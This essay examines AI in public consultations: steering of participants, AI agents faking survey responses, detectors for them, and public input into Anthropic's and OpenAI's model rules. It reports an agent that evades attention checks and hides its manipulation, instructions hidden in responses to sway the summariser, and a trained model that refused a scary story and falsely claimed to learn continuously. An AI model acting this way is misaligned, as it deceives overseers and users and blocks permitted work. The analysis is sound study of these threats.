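A model that helps people answer can distort a consultation without changing its average much. Suppose half a town rates a bus plan 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8. A third of each half let a model help, and it pulls their ratings halfway towards its own usual answer, 6. The overall average rises only from 5 to about 5.2, but the gap between the two groups' average ratings shrinks from 6 points to 5. Software used to find common ground would then overestimate how much the groups agree.

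Participants may write similar texts even if their opinions haven't converged, so it helps to collect a private rating before anyone starts writing. AI may help people who write badly express their views better, but researchers can't tell from the finished text whether a model polished an opinion or supplied one.

### Respondents who are not people

Some responses to online surveys may come from AI rather than people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that pollsters use to catch careless people and simple bots. It also declined nearly all the tasks that are too hard for most humans, where succeeding would have exposed it. When Westwood instructed it to favour one party, it changed its answers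 about candidates but still reported its assigned party affiliation, so weighting the sample by party wouldn't have caught the manipulation.

Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. In a poll of 1,600 people, a lead of one percentage point is 16 answers, so 17 fake answers for the other candidate would reverse it. Seventeen dishonest humans could do the same, although AI makes it cheaper. A one-point lead is also well inside the margin of error, so the poll didn't show who was ahead even without the fake answers.

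Passing a survey's checks is easier than getting into a polling panel and staying there. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood didn't test the harder task, and that good panels track their members' accounts and behaviour over time. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Westwood accepts that an attacker would need accounts and invitations, and thinks polls that choose phone numbers or addresses at random are probably immune.

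Estimates of how common AI agents are differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. Agents made up at most 1% of respondents on every platform except Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where the figure was 11–16% and most of the suspected agents looked like old-fashioned bots. Prolific paid for the research and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. The test also used only five kinds of agent, so it is weak evidence of whether the detector would catch an agent designed to evade it.

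*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform. Among people who took the tests in person, 2.4% failed. If humans online failed at the same rate and every AI agent failed, agents would make up about 4% to 40% of participants. These figures could be too high, because people at home may be more careless than those tested in person, or may ask a chatbot for help.

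Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys in mid-2025 and looked for people who used AI to help with written answers. Suspected use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They had only about 50 people per condition and could not confirm their suspicions, but the choice of platform still seems to matter a great deal.

Detecting AI agents among survey respondents is hard because most respondents are human. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie found that existing text detectors did little better than chance against agents imitating a particular person. Their own method uses behaviour across the whole survey, such as whether the answers are suspiciously even in length. With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of humans, it catches about 28% of agents. If 100 of 10,000 respondents are agents, it flags about 28 of them along with 495 humans, so organisers who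 removed everyone flagged would mostly be removing humans.

### Campaigns, exaggeration and writing for the summariser

Real people can manipulate a consultation too. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in which people share tips on getting into paid surveys and buy and sell worker accounts. They want money, so their answers are mostly noise, which can still produce a false finding. In Britain, the organisers of a widely publicised survey that reported a rise in church attendance had to withdraw it. Meneses's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making* links the case to bogus respondents and AI-assisted fraud.

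Open consultations have a different problem, because one person can use a language model to send 5,000 letters that all look different. A campaign that asks 5,000 supporters to send the same letter is legitimate, and officials can easily recognise the copies. Officials should therefore report how many verified people made an argument separately from how many times it appears, and use a random sample to estimate how common a view is.

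Participants may also exaggerate, which pays off when organisers average the ratings. Comparing public ratings with private choices between specific options can reveal this.

Text written to influence the summariser is harder to spot. A participant could repeat the exact name of a theme so that the software counts it, or hide an instruction telling the model to treat their point as the main one. Labelling each response separately limits the damage, because one response then can't affect how the model labels the others. Organisers can also plant a few such responses in a test run and see whether the summary changes. If removing one response out of 10,000 changes the summary's main conclusion, the summary is unreliable even if nobody cheated.

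### Learning or steering

Suppose that 52% of people support a proposal without AI and 58% support it after using an AI tool. The six points could be learning, steering or both. To find out, the organisers could:

1. Record people's private answers before they use the tool. Asking can make people stick to their first answer, so it is best to ask only a random half.
2. Randomly assign people to the tool, to no AI, or to a written briefing with the same facts that both sides have checked.
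3. Give two more groups assistants with opposite slants, tell them so afterwards, and leave their answers out of the official result.
4. Ask everyone again at the end and some weeks later.
5. Show people what the system recorded and let them correct it.
6. Verify that each participant is a real, eligible person who has answered only once.

With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the six-point difference is about 4.4 points, so the tool probably had some effect. These comparisons help to explain it:

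| Further comparison | Suggests learning | Suggests steering |
|---|---|---|
| Written briefing, no AI | Support is also about 58% | Support stays near 52% |
| Assistants with opposite slants | The two groups end close together | They end far apart |
| Factual questions | Support rose mainly among people who learned something relevant | It rose as much among people who learned nothing |
| Arguments the tool left out, shown afterwards | Support stays near 58% | Support falls back towards 52% |

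None of these checks is conclusive alone. If the written briefing has no effect, the conversation may just have made people think harder, as it seems to have done in Li and colleagues' trial. Comparing the opposite slants shows how easily people can be steered on the topic, but not whether the ordinary tool steers them. A mild slant could explain the whole six points if the two groups end at 63% and 47%, but probably not if they end at 53% and 51%.

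The most direct test of whether the AI swayed people by leaving out arguments is to show them those arguments. The no-AI group should see them too, because they might lower support in anyone. If support falls from 58% to 53% in the AI group but stays at 52% in the no-AI group, about five points of the original six-point gap depended on people hearing a selective case.

The later survey shows whether a government can still rely on the result, but it can't show whether participants changed their views because they learned something or because they were steered, since the effects of persuasion can last and considered opinions can fade.

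Corrections catch cases where the system misreported someone, but they can't catch a shift in a person's view that the person hasn't noticed, because the record will look accurate to them. People may also defer to what the system shows them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed about 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. Judging faces isn't like judging policy, but it is still safer to record a person's own answer before showing them the system's version.

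Identity checks can introduce bias. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, tested three ways of screening 11,114 respondents. Removing bogus respondents generally improved the data, but matching people to a national voter file increased error because it also removed genuine respondents. Organisers should publish the result with and without the people who fail the check. Identity checks also don't prevent a verified person from pasting in a chatbot's answer.

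Small consultations can't run all these checks. To measure an effect of two percentage points with a margin of error of two points, organisers would need about 4,700 people in each group. It makes more sense for developers to test a tool on large samples before anyone uses it, and for each consultation to keep a small group without AI for comparison.

### Whether people are any more neutral

Human interviewers ask leading questions, moderators favour some speakers, and pollsters choose the wording. People can also cheat without AI. In August 2026, the mayor of Los Angeles publicised a favourable poll that turned out to be invented. *The fake L.A. mayor poll adds to challenges* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that experts consider this extremely rare. An AI tool could therefore have some influence and still be an improvement on human-run methods.

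Few studies directly compare AI's influence on participants with a human's. The persuasion experiments compared chatbots with advertisements or written messages, not with a person having the same conversation. The Copenhagen trial compared AI and human interviewers but didn't measure whether either changed anyone's mind. The closest comparison is the Habermas Machine experiment, in which the human mediators' statements seemed more influenced by the writer's own opinion than the AI's did.

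Even if an AI interviewer is no more biased than the average person, it can distort results more than a team of human interviewers would. Suppose 50 human interviewers each shift support by a random amount, typically 5 points, some up and some down. If they conduct equal numbers of interviews, their biases mostly cancel, and the combined effect is typically about 5/√50, or 0.7 points. If one model conducts every interview and shifts support by 5 points, the result is off by 5 points. The human team loses this advantage if its members share a bias, for example because the same sponsor trained them.

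An AI interviewer is easier to test than a human one. Developers can have the same AI interview thousands of people, change one instruction at a time, and publish the questions it asked. Researchers could settle much of the argument about AI influence by randomly assigning people to a human or an AI interviewer with the same interview guide, then comparing how much people's private answers change and how much the results vary between interviewers.

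## Using the results to set rules for AI and public policy

A consultation can record people's views accurately and still have little effect on the decision. Someone has to choose which findings matter, turn them into rules and get the rules approved, and findings can be dropped or changed at each step. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough detail for outsiders to follow much of this process.

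### From public votes to a chatbot's principles

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model compares pairs of responses using a written list of principles, called a constitution. Developers then use the model's choices much as they use human raters' choices in RLHF. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles more easily than the opaque choices of hired raters.

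Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the last month and read about it in the last four months. The sample therefore probably contained too many people interested in AI. The organisers expected little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but many people who have heard of it never discuss it.

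Participants used Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers had supplied 21 statements to get them started. They then turned the results into a constitution:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. "The AI should report illegal activity" counted as irrelevant because new principles wouldn't give the model that ability.
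2. They scored each statement by multiplying the shares of Polis's two opinion groups that agreed with it.
3. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
4. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final constitution had 75 principles.

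The cut-off in the third step was a score of 0.723, which requires about 85% support in both groups. A statement with 80% support in each would score 0.64 and fail. This is much stricter than a majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

The strict cut-off protects each group from rules it dislikes, but it also excludes statements on which the groups disagree. For example, the constitution omits both a statement that put the common good above individual preferences and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The chatbot still has to respond when these values conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

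Chance also affected which statements near the cut-off were selected. If the votes were evenly spread, each of the 275 statements got about 139 votes, including about 49 from the smaller group. With so few votes, that group's measured support could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low. The organisers could have tested this by drawing random subsets of the voters and checking which principles were still selected.

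### What the training changed

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its standard one, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people.

The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school maths. The public model showed less social bias than the standard model in all nine categories tested. Human raters found the two about equally helpful but rated the standard model slightly more harmless. Its lead of 22 Elo points corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

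On political questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every US political group than the standard model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People may want a chatbot whose answers don't match their own opinions, so measuring how closely the two match can't show whether the chatbot behaves as they want.

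Some principles had odd effects. One favoured the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said it learned continuously, while the standard model said that its knowledge didn't change with new experiences. Participants presumably wanted an AI that improves, but a training method that compares texts can reward a model for claiming to improve. Another principle favoured the "least scary" response, and the public model refused to write a scary story. Whoever proposed that principle may have only wanted AI itself not to be frightening.

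Participants might have spotted these problems if the organisers had shown them examples of the model's behaviour, as Huang and colleagues suggest for future projects. The researchers report no vote on the final constitution or the trained model. They had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether it followed each one. The experiment therefore shows that public input can change a model, but doesn't establish whether the result is what the public wanted.

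The participants' instructions stated that Anthropic would use the rules "to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", but the public model was a research model. The clearest effect on a product came in 2024, when Anthropic wrote in its documentation for the Claude 3 models that it had added a principle on disability rights drawn from this research.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

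In OpenAI's first large exercise of this kind, in June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked statements about what would make AI safe for the public. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, they ranked avoiding overreliance on poorly understood AI highest and worries about excessive regulation lowest. OpenAI had agreed to be a "committed audience", which meant attending a discussion with six of the participants and responding to the report, but it had not agreed to change anything.

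OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 chatbot requests on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible responses to each request, and explained the ranking. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the US.

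A language model read the Model Spec, which participants did not read, and ranked the same responses they did. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The main disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it looks. If OpenAI counted pairs of responses, random rankings would agree with people's rankings half the time. The ranking model had also learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people even without the Spec. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the responses without the Spec.

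OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one version, a language model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In another, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked them against participants' reasons. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated version missed, such as how people wanted the chatbot to handle an indirect hint of suicidal intent, although one researcher couldn't read responses from a million people.

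### Which disagreements changed the text

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows political content for a broad audience and makes clear that this applies to any topic, politician or party.

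OpenAI rejected one larger change and postponed another. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI thought the risk of mass political targeting was too great. A large share also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this eventually, but said it needed more research and safeguards first. Two months later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that the company would allow erotic content. Because OpenAI intended this before the survey, the announcement isn't good evidence that the survey changed its mind.

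OpenAI had a reasonable argument on political targeting. Someone who reads a single tailored message can't see what happens when a campaign sends millions of them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, tailoring made arguments only slightly more persuasive, but a campaign could also use it to make contradictory promises to different groups. Still, a company with the power to overrule the public could also use it for bad reasons. OpenAI published the proposals it rejected and its reasons, which at least lets outsiders judge those decisions.

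The company didn't ask participants whether its final proposals reflected what they had meant. A second round, like the one planned for Waves in Camden, could have done this.

Summarising the data can also remove disagreements before any official sees them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria that OpenAI's participants used to judge responses. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while the short version keeps up to four compatible ones per request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and others wanted relevant Islamic context. The short version omits both demands.

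In a follow-up with 982 people, both versions correctly predicted a little over 60% of the time which of two responses a person would prefer, so the short version lost hardly any accuracy on average. But average accuracy is a poor test of whether the short version represents minorities, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

The full version has a subtler bias, which favors the criteria OpenAI supplied over those participants wrote. Its scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Many people rated the supplied criteria, but only the participant who wrote a criterion could rate it. A supplied criterion rated by 16 people therefore scores twice as high as a participant's criterion with the same average rating.

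### Who has the final say

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and that staff from several departments approve the final text after considering public input, among other things. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) says that OpenAI's usage policy overrides the Spec if the two conflict. But OpenAI publishes the Spec and its version history, so outsiders can check whether a change survives later revisions. For models from six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the institute found no detailed specification that the public could compare with its own views.

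Both companies also asked only how a chatbot should behave, which limited what people could influence. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists other decisions the public could have a say in, including whether to build a system at all, what data to train it on and what tests it must pass before release. The 2023 participants cared more about good governance than about any single risk, so rules for a chatbot's answers address only part of what they wanted.

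A consultation's influence on policy is easiest to trace when the government says beforehand what it will do with the result. British Columbia's citizens' assembly, which didn't use AI, recommended a new voting system in 2004. The government had promised a referendum on the recommendation, with 60% support needed to pass. The proposal failed in 2005 because only 57.7% voted in favour.

The influence of advisory consultations is harder to establish. Taiwan is the best-known example of a government using Polis. In 2015, its vTaiwan project asked people how to regulate Uber, and the government's later rules reflected some of the points participants agreed on. But the government did not have to follow vTaiwan's results, and commentators disagree about the project's record. RAND's reading list includes one article that calls Taiwan "the Poster Child of Digital Democracy" and another that calls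 its attempt to digitise democracy "a Huge Flop".

One success can't settle that dispute, because it doesn't show how many other consultations changed nothing. Even when a law matches a consultation's result, the ministry may have planned it anyway. A better record would list every consultation and compare the government's position beforehand with its final decision. Such a record matters because the final decision can differ from the result, as when South Korea's pension reform set benefits below the level that the 2024 citizens' panel had chosen.

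### Advice or binding decisions

*LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale*, an online essay, argues for giving AI summaries political influence. Elections let people choose between candidates but reveal little about their views on particular issues. A language model could combine what millions of people write into a statement of their "collective views", which voters could compare with what the government does. The statement could also directly shape new laws.

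Several readers objected that people know what is wrong with their lives better than they know how to fix it. The essay's author partly agreed, and suggested that the system separate complaints such as "My cost of living is too high" from proposed remedies such as lower taxes. This would leave experts some room to choose remedies, but whoever designs the system would have to decide what counts as a complaint and what counts as a remedy. People also care which remedies are used, apart from whether they work. Someone who opposes deportation wouldn't drop the objection because deportation turned out to reduce housing costs.

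Another reader pointed out that choosing legislators at random would be much simpler than using a language model. Those legislators could also question officials and amend a law, which a summary can't do.

Revel and Pénigaud would use AI to discover shared views but not to make binding decisions. They also warn against using it to justify political decisions after the fact. This is a serious risk because the same rankings can produce different winners under different counting rules. A minister who sees the rankings first may be able to choose the rule that gives the result they want and still claim public support. With AI, the minister could also generate twenty summaries and publish the one that best supports their decision.

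Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing the question, the counting rule and the instructions for the AI before they collect any answers. They can also keep the original responses so that outsiders can repeat the analysis.

The best argument for binding results is that governments and companies can ignore advice, which makes taking part a waste of time. But a binding result would make decision-makers act on any errors in the sample or the summary, and people who didn't take part never agreed to accept it. A reasonable compromise is to require decision-makers to accept or reject each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons. An independent body could check the response. For a decision that is hard to reverse, a referendum could follow, as in British Columbia.

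### One rule for everyone or a model for each person

Some choices don't need a collective answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of a group in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. A model trained on their combined preferences will tend to be direct with everyone, while a personalised model could give each person the style they like.

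Gârbacea calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. That holds only if the model rarely misjudges people. If it guesses each person's preference correctly 80% of the time, it suits 80 people out of 100 instead of just the 60 who like direct answers, but 12 of those 60 now get caveats. If 90 of the 100 liked direct answers, the personalised model would do worse overall than one that was direct with everyone. Letting people choose a setting avoids much of this problem and removes the need to learn their preferences from ratings that may be unstable.

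Another risk of personalisation is that a model can use someone's beliefs to tell them what they want to hear or to manipulate them. Gârbacea would therefore personalise tone, length and technical detail freely, but require safeguards on subjects that involve people's values. Standards for factual accuracy, safety and protection against harm to others would stay the same for everyone.

Public policy leaves less room for individual choice. A street can't have one speed limit for people who like driving fast and another for people who don't. AI also needs common rules wherever one person's use affects others. For example, tailored political messages target someone other than the person who requests them. People also have to decide together which AI behaviour users can change.

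OpenAI's Spec already makes a similar distinction. Users can override many of its defaults, but not its hard rules, such as those on serious harm. OpenAI says that the more authority a rule has, the less likely public proposals to change it are to succeed. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that individuals can't change for themselves. Some of these rules depend on technical knowledge or law, which may justify caution, but they are also the ones for which a collective decision matters most.

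### Measuring how far a system responds

Bachmann and colleagues propose testing an AI system as if it were a voting rule. The system receives a request X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n people, and produces an outcome Y:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

Researchers can then count how often it violates conditions that a good voting rule should meet:

- **Participation:** nobody gets an outcome they like less because they stated their preferences.
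- **Unanimity:** the system doesn't choose an outcome if everyone prefers another one that it could have produced.
- **Majority:** the same, but when only a majority prefers the other outcome.
- **Pareto efficiency:** the system doesn't choose an outcome if another would be better for someone and no worse for anyone.

To test participation, researchers would run the system with and without one person's preferences and ask which outcome that person likes better. Suppose that in 100 tests, adding the preferences makes the outcome better 55 times, worse 15 times and no different 30 times. The system meets the condition in 85% of the tests. But a system that ignores everyone would score 100%, because stating a preference never changes the outcome. Researchers should therefore also report how often people's input improves the outcome, which is 55% here and zero for the system that ignores everyone.

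The other conditions are harder to test because a language model can produce so many responses. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing the chosen outcome with a sample of alternatives, or with what the system produces when it receives no preferences. The second method is easier, but it would again fail to detect a system that ignores its input, since the two outcomes would be the same.

The majority condition also can't always hold, because every choice violates it in a majority cycle like the one between coal, gas and wind. Researchers would have to separate these unavoidable violations from avoidable ones. They would also need to run each test several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

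Bachmann and colleagues haven't tried the method on a real system. They expect to use AI to predict which outcomes people prefer, so errors in those predictions could be mistaken for failures to respond, or could hide real ones. Asking people directly would be more reliable. For example, Anthropic could ask the people who voted on its public constitution to compare unlabelled responses from the public and standard models and say which they prefer.

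The same approach can cover a series of decisions. If the same 40% of people lose every time, each decision may respect the majority, but the minority never gets anything. Bachmann and colleagues suggest checking whether a group's influence over time matches its size, which would mean that 40% of the people could influence about four decisions in ten. This could give minorities a fairer share even when each decision has to apply to everyone.
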